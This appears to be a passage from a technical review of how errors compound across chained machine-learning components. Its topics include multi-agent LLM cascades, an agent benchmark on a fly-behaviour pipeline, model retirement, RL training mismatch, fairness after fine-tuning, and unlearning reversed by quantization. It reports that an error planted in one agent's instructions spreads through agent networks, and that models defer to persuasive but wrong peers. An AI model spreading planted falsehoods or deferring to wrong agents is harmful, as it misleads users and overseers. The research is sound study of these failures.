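The constants *K* and *c* depend on how strongly the models react to their inputs, how noisy the explanations are and how many features there are. This is the same recursion as before, with *K* in place of *L* and *c* in place of *ε*, except that the first error need not be zero. The bound grows exponentially with the length of the chain only if *K* is greater than 1. If *K* is less than 1, the first term shrinks towards zero and the rest stays below *c*/(1 − *K*). Hopkins and colleagues add that the bound is tight, meaning it cannot be improved in general, though a typical chain need not come close to it.

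A chain with only one feature shows what makes *K* large. Suppose each company's output changes by *a* when its input changes by 1, and its estimate of *a* has a random error with standard deviation *σ*. Then *K* = *a*² + *σ*². If *a* = 1, any random error makes *K* greater than 1. With *σ* = 0.1, the typical error is 10% for one company and 32% for a chain of ten.

If *a* = 0.5, then *K* is only 0.26 and the error shrinks along the chain. But the true effect also halves at every stage, and the typical error rises from 20% of the true effect for one company to 69% for ten. An applicant who wants to know which of her qualifications matters most needs this relative error to be small, and a small *K* does not guarantee that.

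The theorem assumes that the errors average zero, have the same variance and are independent of everything upstream. It also assumes that the models respond smoothly to small changes in the applicant's data, that their inputs average zero, and that there is a limit to how strongly they react. The result applies only as the changes that LIME tries become very small. Real hiring tools may not meet all these conditions. A rule that rejects everyone with less than five years of experience is not smooth at five years. And if every company uses the same explanation software with the same bias, the errors won't average zero. Ten estimates that are all 10% too high multiply to a figure 2.6 times the true one, which is much worse than the random errors above.

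The researchers also simulated trees of companies rather than a single line. In a tree, each model takes the outputs of several suppliers, which have several suppliers of their own. The models were small neural networks, and the "applicants" were random points with 12 features. In each of 50 trials, they compared two explanations for each of 100 applicants, one assembled along the supply chain and one that LIME calculated with access to the whole system.

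The two explanations became less similar as the trees got deeper or wider. The researchers then measured how far an applicant would have to change her features to reverse the decision if she followed each explanation. Following the supply-chain explanation consistently required a larger change, and the difference, which they call the recourse error, grew with the depth and width of the tree. The squared difference between the explanations rose for the median applicant and for the badly explained ones, but seemed to fall very slightly for the best-explained tenth.

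Synthetic data let the researchers build trees of any shape and explain every decision with full access, which no employer could do with its suppliers' real products. The simulation shows that the problem can occur outside the theorem's narrow conditions. But it can't show how large the problem is in real hiring, where features are related to one another and some changes, like an extra degree, are much harder to make than others. The comparison is also imperfect because the explanation of the whole system is itself a LIME estimate. If LIME works less well on deeper systems, some of the growing difference comes from errors in that estimate rather than from the supply chain.

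### Guarantees that survive combination

Some chains can be proven to work reasonably well even when one of their stages makes bad predictions. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that use unreliable predictions with mathematical guarantees. A consistency guarantee limits how bad the result can be when the prediction is right, and a robustness guarantee limits how bad it can be however wrong the prediction is. Smoothness describes how the limit rises as the prediction error grows.

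Their example is a skier who can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 10, and doesn't know how many days she will ski. Without a forecast, she can rent for nine days and buy on the tenth, and pay at most 1.9 times the cost of the best choice in hindsight. If a program predicts the number of days, she might buy on day 5 when it predicts ten or more, and otherwise on day 20. This lowers the limit to 1.4 times when the forecast is right, but raises it to 2.9 times when the forecast is wrong.

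A robust stage like this stops errors from growing further. Even if the forecast came from a chain of a hundred faulty programs, the skier would pay at most 2.9 times the best price.

Guarantees for separate components can also combine, most simply when their costs add. If the skier uses the same rule for skis and for boots, and her total cost is the sum of the two, that total is at most 2.9 times the best possible total. This stops being true if the decisions affect each other, for example if buying skis leaves her without enough money for boots.

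The other case is a cascade. Suppose an error of *η* in the snow data puts the forecast off by at most 2*η* days, and a forecast that is off by *x* days makes the skier pay at most 1 + *x*/10 times the best price. If the error in the snow data is 3, the forecast is off by at most 6 days, so she pays at most 1.6 times the best price. In general, if an input error of *η* causes an error of at most *g*(*η*) in the first stage's output, and the second stage has a limit *f*(*x*) that never falls as its input error *x* grows, the limit for the whole chain is *f*(*g*(*η*)).

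This works because the second guarantee uses the same measure of error as the first and covers every forecast the first stage could produce. The medical scribe fails the first condition because its note-writer has no guarantee stated in numbers of wrong words. Zhao and colleagues warn that connecting components with guarantees does not automatically guarantee the whole, even when the architecture looks sound. They also point out that free text has no standard measure of error, and that a language model's predictions would need a new mathematical model and proof. For chains of language models, we mostly have to rely on measurements.

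### What gets lost between language models

Fernandez (2026), in *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades*, measured whether distinctions between texts survive a chain of three language-model stages. The chain rated how true political claims were on a six-point scale from "pants-fire" to "true". A Collector wrote a neutral report of each claim, an Evaluator wrote a critical assessment of the report, and a Decider chose a rating after reading only the assessment.

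Fernandez used software that turns each text into a point in space, with similar texts close together. For every stage, he averaged the points belonging to each correct label and calculated the mean distance between these averages. This "separation" was 0.1480 for the original claims and 0.1484 after the Collector. After the Evaluator, it was 0.1328, which is 10.3% lower than for the original claims. So rewriting texts doesn't necessarily reduce the separation between labels, and the loss in this chain came from the critical assessment.

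The final labels clustered in the middle of the scale. In a test of GPT-4.1-mini on 50 claims, the Decider labelled 48% "half-true" and 42% "barely-true". Ten of the claims were "mostly-true", but the Decider never used that label, so it got all ten wrong. A single model that did the whole job used a wider range of labels.

In another experiment on a different sample, Fernandez tried other Evaluators. The separation of the claims started at 0.1415. It fell to 0.1015 when the Evaluator weighed arguments for and against, and was 0.1418 when the Evaluator passed the report on unchanged. It rose to 0.2052 when the Evaluator looked for reasons to believe the claim.

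A stage that sees only an earlier stage's report can still make true and false claims easier to tell apart. Information theory shows that it cannot add information about the original, but it can make the information easier to use, as a doctor does when she writes "kidney failure" next to a blood-test result. Separation measures only how easily true and false claims can be told apart, and greater separation need not mean better decisions. The Evaluator that looked for reasons to believe also pushed the final labels strongly towards "mostly-true" and "true".

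The evidence is limited. Several experiments used only 50 examples, and Fernandez did not control for changes in length and style, which could also move the points. The first version of the paper reported a fall of 41.7% for the political claims, but some prompts were in Italian while the claims were in English. With English prompts, the fall was 10.3%. Fernandez also found falls of 28.2% for film reviews and 9.1% for synthetic descriptions of emergency patients, so the direction of the effect seems more reliable than its size.

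A chain can also spread a falsehood that was never in the input. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) tested this by planting an error in the first agent's instructions and counting how many agents adopted it. In simple chains, the error spread one agent at a time. It can spread faster if agents receive messages from several others, because repetition makes it more convincing. If each of three agents has a 30% chance of persuading a fourth, and these chances are independent, the fourth has a 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, chance of adopting the error. The paper's model has a threshold much like *L* = 1, above which a single error can quickly reach much of the network.

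### The fly-behaviour pipeline

In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents on writing software for single stages of a scientific analysis and for the whole analysis. The analysis uses videos of fruit flies in which scientists have used light to alter the activity of certain neurons. Its seven stages track the flies' bodies, put their paths into common coordinates, track 21 points on each fly, calculate features of its behaviour, detect walking, divide each leg's motion into steps, and test whether the neurons affect walking.

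The last stage is a statistical comparison of ten lines of flies with a control group. The table shows how often two of the agents passed this stage in three attempts, with their average scores in brackets. A score of 1 is a pass.

| Test of the statistical comparison | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | Codex with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The stage alone | 3 of 3 (1.00) | 1 of 3 (0.73) |
| The whole pipeline | 0 of 3 (0.47) | 0 of 3 (0.30) |
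| The whole pipeline, with correct body tracking supplied | 0 of 3 (0.53) | 0 of 3 (0.33) |
| The whole pipeline, with all earlier results supplied | 2 of 3 (0.93) | 1 of 3 (0.83) |

No agent ever passed body tracking, even on its own, and these two agents also never passed the task of dividing leg movements into steps. This is therefore not a clear case of stages that work alone and fail together. The product rule would already predict that the whole pipeline fails. It also explains why correct body tracking made so little difference, since the bad leg data still reached the last stage.

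Supplying all the earlier results is more informative. The researchers kept the statistical software each agent had written as part of the whole pipeline and replaced only its inputs. Codex then did about as well as it had on the stage alone, which suggests that bad inputs had caused its failure. Claude Code recovered most but not all of its score, so its statistical software was probably also somewhat worse than the version it wrote as a separate task. With three attempts per agent, small differences may be due to chance.

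The researchers scored three stages, including walking detection, independently of earlier results, so errors from earlier stages could not affect their scores. The agents still did worse on them when they had to build the whole pipeline. They trained networks for less time or left out useful techniques. Nearly half of the model files they submitted for point tracking and walking detection did not follow the format in the instructions, so the researchers could not evaluate them. Neither the product rule nor the recursion accounts for this drop in quality, because both assume that a component is equally good whether or not the same agent has to build six others.

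### When later stages repair errors

A later stage can sometimes catch an error before it does damage. Suppose each of the ten steps succeeds 95% of the time and is followed by a checker that corrects 80% of its errors. Each step then succeeds 99% of the time, and the success rate of the chain rises from 60% to about 90%. But the checker may also change right results to wrong ones. If it does this to 5% of the right results, each step succeeds only 94.25% of the time, and the success rate of the chain falls to about 55%, which is worse than with no checker. When most results are right, even a small rate of false corrections can cancel the benefit of checking.

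Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured error correction in groups of AI agents. They tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. In one structure, several agents worked separately and a program joined their results without checking them. In another, a coordinating agent checked the others' work before combining it.

When agents checked one another's work, or a coordinator checked it, they made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent. The reduction was largest, at 31.4%, in financial analysis, where numbers are relatively easy to verify. Without any checking, errors rose by 4.6%. But when agents reported to a coordinator and also talked among themselves, errors from accumulated rounding and unit conversion were more common than with a single agent.

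Fewer factual errors did not necessarily mean better results. Across all the tasks, a single agent succeeded 46.6% of the time and a group with a coordinator 46.3%. Kim and colleagues gave single agents and groups the same total amount of computation, so a group that uses some of it on messages has less left for the task. The coordinator still raised the success rate in financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, but lowered it from 56.8% to 28.2% in a planning task based on the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before.

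The same study reports that errors grew 17.2-fold among agents working separately but only 4.4-fold with a coordinator. These figures estimate, from the text the agents produce, how much extra computational work coordination failures cause, not how many answers were wrong. Agents working separately failed in 63.0% of tasks and single agents in 53.4%, a ratio of only about 1.2. The agents behind the 17.2 figure also worked side by side, so it does not measure how errors grow along a sequential chain.

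More capable models may not be better at correcting one another's errors. The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that large models in a group agreed almost completely and corrected very few errors, while small models remained more independent. The paper suggests that better models give more persuasive reasons, so other models are more likely to defer to them even when they are wrong.

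This is consistent with the results of Kim and colleagues, because a coordinator assigned to look for inconsistencies may behave differently from an agent that reads another agent's convincing answer before giving its own. Checkers also benefit from evidence that the earlier stage didn't supply, which the medical scribes probably had when they could hear the clinician as well as the interpreter.

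## How replacing or improving one stage can harm the whole

A stage that repairs errors in its input usually learns from examples, so it repairs the kinds of error those examples contained. Improving the stage before it may leave errors of a new kind, which can make the whole system worse.

Suppose a medical scribe's transcriber writes "plant care" every time a doctor says "pantoprazole", and gets every other drug name right. If 20 of every 100 drug names are pantoprazole, the transcriber is 80% accurate on drug names. The developer then fine-tunes the note-writer on these transcripts and on notes that doctors have corrected. It learns to turn "plant care" into "pantoprazole", so all 100 names in the notes are now right.

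The developer then buys a better transcriber. It gets the same 80 names right and also 12 of the 20 mentions of pantoprazole, so its accuracy rises to 92%. It garbles the other eight, each in a different way. The note-writer's training data contained nothing like these spellings, so the note-writer copies them into the notes, whose accuracy falls from 100% to 92%.

Let *a* be the share of names that the transcriber gets right, and *r* the share of its errors that the note-writer repairs. If the note-writer never spoils a correct name, the share of wrong names in the notes is

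(1 − *a*)(1 − *r*)

The product was 0.2 × 0 = 0 before the change and is 0.08 × 1 = 0.08 after it. The transcriber's specification gives only *a*. Neither component's specification can include *r*, because *r* depends on both components.

Co-adaptation is this kind of fit between a stage and the usual behaviour of its neighbours, including their mistakes. Retraining the note-writer on the new transcripts may restore the fit, but only if the new errors are regular enough to learn. "Plant care" was regular in this sense because it always meant the same drug. Suppose the new transcriber instead writes "omeprazole", the name of a similar drug, in the eight cases it gets wrong. The note-writer then cannot tell from the name alone which drug the doctor meant, however much the developer retrains it.

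### Entanglement, from Google to image captions

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google (2015) summed up the general problem as "changing anything changes everything". If the typical values of one of a model's inputs change, the best weights for all the others may change too.

They also warned about correction cascades. A team that has a model for one problem and needs to solve a similar one may train a second model to correct the first model's output, because that takes less work than starting again. Another team may then correct the second model with a third. Eventually the teams may reach a deadlock, in which improving any one model harms the models that correct it.

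One solution is to keep the models separate and combine their answers, but Sculley and colleagues point out that this creates a new dependence. Suppose three models answer ten questions and the majority wins. Model A is wrong on questions 1 and 2, B on 3 and 4, and C on 5 and 6. Each is 80% accurate, but the majority is always right. If a new version of A is wrong only on question 3, its accuracy rises to 90%. But A and B now outvote C on that question, so the majority's accuracy falls to 90%.

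Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, measured how correcting one component affects the output of a system that captions photographs. A detector lists words for what is in the picture, a language model turns the words into 500 possible captions without seeing the picture, and a reranker chooses the best one. The researchers paid online workers to correct one component's output, fed the corrected version to the rest of the system, and asked people to judge the final captions for 1,000 images.

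| What the workers corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

Correcting the activities made the captions slightly worse, although the difference, seven images in a thousand, could be due to chance. Individual images show the mechanism more clearly. In one, the detector had wrongly listed a computer next to a teddy bear wearing glasses. When the workers removed the computer from the list, the language model, which rated a teddy bear in glasses as unlikely, produced a caption about a person.

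On average, though, the gains from separate repairs nearly added up to the gain from making them all. Correcting the detector, language model and reranker separately gained 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 points, which sum to 27.5, while correcting all three at once gained 29.1. A system can therefore contain clear cases of entanglement and still respond fairly predictably overall. The experiment was most useful for deciding which component to repair, because the system's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker.

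A mismatch can also arise when a model's training data differs from the data it later receives. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, use the term "data cascades" for data problems that compound into harm downstream. They interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. Of these, 49 (92%) had experienced at least one data cascade, and 24 had experienced two or more in a single project. In one example, models trained on clean images to detect eye disease failed in use when images had small specks of dust on them. The 92% is a share of the people interviewed, so it can't be used as an estimate of how many AI projects fail in this way.

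### Improvements that survive retraining as failures

Nushi and colleagues left the later components unchanged after an upgrade, whereas a careful developer would retrain them. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fixes That Fail* that improving one model can make a downstream model worse even after the downstream model is retrained. They call such an upgrade a "self-defeating improvement".

To explain how this can happen, they split the downstream model's error into parts. Let *E* be its actual error rate and *E*₀ the lowest error rate that any system could achieve from the original data. Let *E*₁ be the lowest that any downstream model could achieve from the upstream model's output, and *E*₂ the lowest for the type of downstream model that the developers use. Then

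*E* − *E*₀ = (*E*₁ − *E*₀) + (*E*₂ − *E*₁) + (*E* − *E*₂)

The equation is always true because the middle terms cancel. It is useful because an upgrade that increases *E* must also increase at least one of the three brackets, and each bracket increases for a different reason.

- Upstream error, *E*₁ − *E*₀, grows when the new output lacks something that the downstream model needs. The transcriber that writes "omeprazole" for two different drugs is an example.
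- Approximation error, *E*₂ − *E*₁, grows when the downstream model is too simple to use the new output. For example, more accurate positions for a set of points may leave two groups that no straight line can separate, which is a problem for a model that can only draw straight lines.
- Estimation error, *E* − *E*₂, grows when a good downstream model exists but the developers have too few training examples to find it.

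A system with two upstream models can also have a compatibility error, in which improving one model makes it work less well with the other. This happened when the new version of A began to make the same mistake as B.

The paper's main experiment uses a system like those in self-driving cars. Two cameras photograph the road, and a model estimates each point's disparity, which is how far the point shifts between the left and right images. The system divides a constant by the disparity to get depth, and other models use the depth to detect cars and pedestrians.

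Depth is a constant divided by disparity, so the same error in disparity causes a much larger error in depth for distant points than for near ones. If the constant is 400, a point 10 metres away has a disparity of 40 pixels and a point 40 metres away has one of 10 pixels. Underestimating both disparities by one pixel puts the near point about 0.3 metres too far away and the distant point about 4.4 metres too far away.

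Wu and colleagues trained the original disparity model to minimise errors in depth, which made it concentrate on distant points. They trained the new one to minimise errors in disparity, and its average disparity error was lower (1.21 compared with 1.28). They then trained two types of detector, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, on each model's output. The table shows average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms. The last column shows the result with the true disparities.

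| Detector | Original model | "Improved" model | True disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

Both car detectors got worse with the new model. Its disparity error was lower within 20 metres (about 1.2, compared with 1.32) but higher beyond that (about 1.2, compared with 1.1), where most of the cars were. The detectors' scores fell by only about one point, and the paper gives no margins of error, but both detectors also lost about one point when scored on a view from above.

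The pedestrian result is odder, because the researchers tested only on pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new disparity model was better. They suspected that noisy data about distant pedestrians had made it harder for the detectors to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they removed distant pedestrians from the training data, both detectors scored higher with the new disparity model than with the old one. Point-RCNN scored 34.20 against 30.53, and the other detector scored 46.14 against 44.10. This supports their explanation, but 34.20 is still no better than the 34.42 that Point-RCNN scored with the original disparity model and training data.

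In the car experiment, the new disparity model was better only by a measure that didn't suit the task, so one could fairly say it was never an improvement. But a team that supplies disparity estimates to many customers has to choose some measure, and a customer who reads in an accurate specification that it fell from 1.28 to 1.21 has no reason to expect worse car detection. The last column also shows that better estimates can help a great deal if they are better in the right places.

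Training all the models together could prevent some of these failures, but this is often impossible when different companies own them. Two downstream models may also need opposite things from the same upstream model. Wu and colleagues therefore suggest standardising what a model passes on, for instance by calibrating its confidence so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. They also suggest training downstream models to tolerate changes in their input, and building tools to diagnose which kind of error has grown. They did not test these proposals. Calibration would probably not have helped the car detectors, which needed more accurate information about distant cars.

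### When the model behind an application changes

A developer that runs a model itself can decline to upgrade it, but one that rents a model must switch when the provider retires it. In *When the Model Retires*, Hyungjin Lukas Kim (2026) searched GitHub for code changes that moved software off models retired by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the shutdown date. Only 40% of the late changes that reviewers confirmed as genuine were repairs to a live product, so the 82% is not the share of applications that broke. Longer notice seemed to help. About 14% of changes were late for one OpenAI service with a year's notice, compared with 79% to 98% for Anthropic models with 60 to 114 days' notice.

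Some applications hid the failure from their own developers. One that identified dog breeds began to answer "Golden Retriever" every time. Programmers often write code that catches an error and substitutes a default answer so that the application keeps running. Here, the default answer made the application appear to work. Reviewers found silent failures in 14 of 180 genuine changes.

A new model that answers slightly differently can be harder to notice than a missing one. The software company Tursio sells a search tool that uses language models to turn questions into database queries. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened when the company ran its existing prompts on newer models. The tool passed all of the company's tests with GPT-4-32k, 98% with GPT-4.1 and 97.3% with GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally, so it could fail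 to sort results when a user asked for a trend "over time". GPT-4.5-preview sometimes added messages that the next program could not read.

Rewriting the prompts brought GPT-4.1 back to 100%. The original 100% makes the old model, GPT-4-32k, look better than it was, because Tursio had developed its prompts and tests around it. This is also an example of co-adaptation, since the old prompts were incomplete and GPT-4-32k happened to fill the gaps the way the developers wanted.

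*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested this idea on updates within the GPT-4o and Llama 3 families. In 22.9% of cases, a model met a requirement less often after an update. Compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the requirements that the prompt left unstated, almost twice the rate for stated ones. After one update, GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce easy-to-skim text.

Average scores can hide such losses. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 test questions, 50 times each. They counted performance on a question as reliably worse if the success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and a statistical test indicated that the drop was unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5.5 averaged 1.9 points higher than GPT-5.4 on a test of following instructions, but did reliably worse on 8.3% of the questions.

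Between GPT-5.5 and Sol, the score on the same test fell 3.9 points under strict marking but only 0.04 points under marking that ignored small format differences. A person reading the answers might not notice this change, but a program that requires an exact format could stop working. Xu and Wu chose tests that the models sometimes fail, so the changes may be less common in easier work.

Replacing a model can also go well. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a customer-service system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. They rejected two open-weight OpenAI models that could not reliably produce the XML format the product requires. Qwen3-32B had a similar problem until the team added examples of the correct format to the prompt. It then answered more questions correctly than the old model, by an estimated 9.8 percentage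 points on the company's own test, with a 90% interval from 4.2 to 16.2. Rewriting the prompt for another candidate, Nova 2 Lite, brought no clear benefit. In this system, the team could keep most of the old prompt, and the step that broke easily was passing the model's output to the program that read it.

### Two programs running the same model

Problems can arise even when two stages run the same model with identical parameters. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes many answers, a program scores them, and training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often use one program, such as vLLM, to generate the answers quickly and another, such as FSDP, to adjust the parameters.

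The method assumes that each token (a word or part of a word) gets the same probability from both programs. In practice the probabilities differ slightly, partly because computers round numbers and the two programs add them in different orders. If a computer keeps three significant figures, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

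The differences are usually tiny, but *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that one program gave some tokens nearly three times the probability the other did. To measure the consequences, the researchers wrote VeXact, which generates answers with exactly the same probabilities as the training software. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B once with vLLM and once with VeXact. With vLLM, the model improved at first, but after step 280 its score on a mathematics test fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, it kept improving and reached 0.534.

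According to the researchers, the mismatch was the only difference between the two runs. Each program also runs the model correctly to within rounding error, so this is a much clearer compositional failure than the mental-health chatbot's.

A smaller experiment suggests why training went wrong. The researchers checked whether the first ten updates of a 1.7-billion-parameter model made tokens from good answers more likely and tokens from bad answers less likely. With vLLM, the probabilities of 17.3% of tokens moved in the wrong direction, compared with none with VeXact.

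Some fixes leave the mismatch in place and correct for it. If the generating program gave a token probability *q* and the training program gives it probability *p*, the correction multiplies the token's influence on training by *k* = *p*/*q*. For example, if *q* is 0.2 and *p* is 0.1, the token appears twice as often as it should, so a *k* of 0.5 halves its influence. This works on average because *q* × *p*/*q* = *p*.

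This correction is only partial, however, because *k* adjusts the choice of the next token but not the text before it, which also came from the generating program, as *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Developers can deal with this by multiplying the ratios for a whole answer, an approach used for *P1-VL* (2026), a model for physics-olympiad problems. But the product can become very large. If *k* is 1.001 for each of 10,000 tokens, the answer's weight is about 22,000, and that answer could outweigh all the others. *QaRL* (2026) describes two common precautions, capping large weights and discarding the samples that have them. Capping brings back some of the original bias, and discarding samples wastes data.

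*FP8-RL* (2026) lists other fixes that reduce the mismatch itself. Developers can make both programs do the same arithmetic in the same order, as VeXact does, though this is somewhat slower. They can also use the FP16 number format, which rounds less coarsely than the usual BF16. Some models send each token to a few specialised sub-networks, and a rounding difference can change which ones. For these models, the training software can reuse the generating program's choices.

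*Beyond Precision* (2026) disputes that rounding is the root of the problem. It argues that the mismatch grows because of how training proceeds, and that developers can control it by reducing the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) when answers suddenly become longer. In its experiments, this kept training stable and gave better results than the standard correction with *k*. The two accounts are compatible if a collapse needs both a numerical difference and adjustments large enough to magnify it. In the VeXact runs, removing the difference was enough to prevent collapse, but this doesn't show that the same difference would cause collapse at every learning rate.

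## Changing a model's weights in several steps

A model's weights usually keep changing after its initial training. One company may fine-tune the model to refuse dangerous requests, a second may fine-tune it again on its own documents, and a third may compress it so that it costs less to run. Each company can test the model at its own step, but the results apply only to the weights as they were then.

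Suppose a model has just two weights, *a* and *b*, which both equal 5. Its answers to everyday questions depend on the sum *a* + *b*, and it refuses dangerous requests as long as *a* is below 6. A tester confirms that it refuses. A developer then fine-tunes it on everyday questions, for which the best sum is 12. Raising only *b*, to 7, would reach that sum and preserve the refusals. But ordinary training raises both weights equally, because both affect the sum equally, and stops at 6 and 6. The model now answers everyday questions perfectly but no longer refuses dangerous requests, although the developer's data contained none.

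Real models have billions of weights, so a step can usually reach its target in a huge number of ways. The table lists the targets of five common steps and what each step leaves free to change.

| Step | What goes in | What the step optimises | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | A model and example answers | The probability of the example answers | Answers to requests unlike the examples |
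| Unlearning | A model, material to forget and usually material to keep | Bad predictions on the first and good ones on the second | How the weights store the change, and behaviour on all other material |
| Distillation | A "teacher" model's outputs and a "student" model | The student's match with those outputs | What else the student picks up from them |
| Pruning | A model and a way to score its weights or blocks | A small loss from deleting the parts with the lowest scores | Rare behaviour that hardly affects the scores |
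| Quantization | A model and, for some methods, sample texts | Closeness of the rounded model to the original | Which individual answers change |

Developers can add to a training step's target, for instance by including examples of refusals or a penalty for unfair decisions, but the addition constrains only that step.

### A fairness constraint that leaves its mark

In their second case study, Hopkins and colleagues examine what happens when an upstream developer trains a model to be fair and a downstream developer then fine-tunes it. They treat the upstream model as a weighted sum of features, *f*ₚ(*x*) = Σ *w*ᵢφᵢ(*x*), where each φᵢ is something the model computes from its input. Fine-tuning keeps the features and replaces the coefficients *w*ᵢ with new ones, *r*ᵢ.

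Let *ε*ₚ be the most that the upstream model's average output changes with a sensitive attribute, such as a patient's sex, and let *ε*ᵥ be the same quantity for the fine-tuned model. The downstream developer may also want to limit dependence on a second attribute, such as age. Call that limit *η*ᵥ. Theorem 2 says that, under certain conditions,

(*ε*ᵥ/*ε*ₚ)·*C*₅ ≤ ‖*r*‖ ≤ *η*ᵥ·*C*₆

Here ‖*r*‖ is the overall size of the new coefficients. *C*₅ and *C*₆ depend on the features, the kinds of constraint and the coefficients of the upstream and downstream models respectively. (The paper's formula for *η*ᵥ contains the upstream model where the text describes the downstream one, presumably a misprint.)

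The theorem does not guarantee that *ε*ᵥ stays small, so fine-tuning can undo the upstream constraint. But undoing it raises the left side and so requires larger coefficients, which may be incompatible with a small *η*ᵥ.

To see why, suppose a model has one feature, which changes by 0.1 with sex and by 0.2 with age, and its upstream coefficient is 1. A downstream developer decides that sex matters for the diagnosis and wants the output to change by 0.5 with sex. The coefficient has to rise to 5, which also raises the output's dependence on age from 0.2 to 1. With many features, the developer might find a combination that avoids this. Because *C*₅ and *C*₆ vary with the coefficients, a developer can't use the theorem to predict how large this side effect will be.

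The researchers measured this drawback in an experiment with over 10,000 image classifiers. They used Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pictured on land or water backgrounds, and treated the background as the sensitive attribute. In their sample, 40% of the pictures showed water birds on water, and each of the other three combinations made up 20%. A classifier can therefore gain accuracy by using the background, even though a fair classifier should ignore it.

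Upstream and downstream training both minimised classification error plus a penalty for unfairness. The researchers varied the strength of the penalty from 0 to 25.6 and used three definitions of fairness. One, demographic parity, requires the classifier to predict "water bird" equally often on both backgrounds. They compared the accuracy that downstream developers could reach at different levels of fairness.

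This trade-off got worse as the upstream constraint got stronger, and it depended more on the choice of upstream constraint than on the choice of downstream constraint. Downstream developers who wanted the same kind of fairness as the upstream developer had no consistent advantage over those who wanted a different kind.

They fine-tuned only the last layer of each classifier, which can recombine the features it receives but cannot create new ones. If the upstream training had weakened a feature that helped to recognise both water and water birds, the downstream developer could not rebuild it. Fine-tuning every layer might have restored the feature, and the negative effect might then have been smaller. The result is most relevant to developers who leave most of a supplier's model unchanged.

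Hopkins and colleagues stress that this is not an argument against fairness, since they expect other upstream choices to have similar effects. Testing whether the fine-tuned model is still fair would not detect the effect they found. The downstream developer would have to compare models fine-tuned from several upstream models to see it.

### Unlearning that rounding reverses

Compression doesn't add any new examples, so one might expect it to preserve what earlier steps achieved. Work on unlearning showed in 2024 that it may not. Developers use unlearning when, for example, someone asks them to remove personal data or a copyrighted book from a model, because training a new model without the material would cost too much. The usual method minimises

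*L*(forget) + *α*·*L*(retain)

The first term penalises the model for retaining the unwanted material and the second for getting worse on material it should keep. *α* sets the balance between them.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested six unlearning methods on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. With methods that included the second term, models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they should have lost, and 83% after quantization to 4 bits.

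The table shows how well models could continue passages from the novels word for word. A higher score means that the model remembers more.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on the novels | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| After one unlearning method | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |

Unlearning persisted after 8-bit quantization, but 4-bit quantization mostly reversed it. The retrained model's results show that rounding does not create knowledge of the novels, so the unlearned model must still have held the text in some form that the full-precision test did not detect.

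The explanation is in the size of the changes. Quantization rounds each weight *w* to a multiple of a step Δ:

*Q*(*w*) = Δ·Round(*w*/Δ), where Δ = max|*w*|/2ᴺ⁻¹

*N* is the number of bits. If the largest weight is 200, Δ is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.56 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 30 to 33. At 4 bits, both values round to 25, so the change disappears. At 8 bits, they round to about 29.7 and 32.8, so a change of about 3.1 remains.

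A small change can still survive if it crosses a boundary between two rounded values. If weights are spread evenly between the boundaries, a change of 3 has a 3/25, or 12%, chance of crossing one at 4 bits. *QUAIL* (2026) similarly explains that two weights less than half a step apart are likely to round to the same value.

Developers deliberately keep the changes small because larger ones would be more likely to damage the model's other abilities. Zhang and colleagues note that a standard unlearning benchmark uses a peak learning rate of 0.00001, compared with 0.0003 in the ordinary training of Llama 3 8B. When the researchers used unlearning methods without the second term, some models forgot everything even at 4 bits, but they had also become useless.

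Zhang and colleagues tried a compromise called SURE, which makes larger changes but only in the parts of the network most involved in the unwanted knowledge. With SURE, the unlearning method in the table scored 16.6 at full precision and 16.4 at 4 bits, so the forgetting persisted. But the 4-bit model scored only 35.5 on related material it was supposed to keep, compared with 51.3 without SURE. SURE was also very sensitive to its settings.

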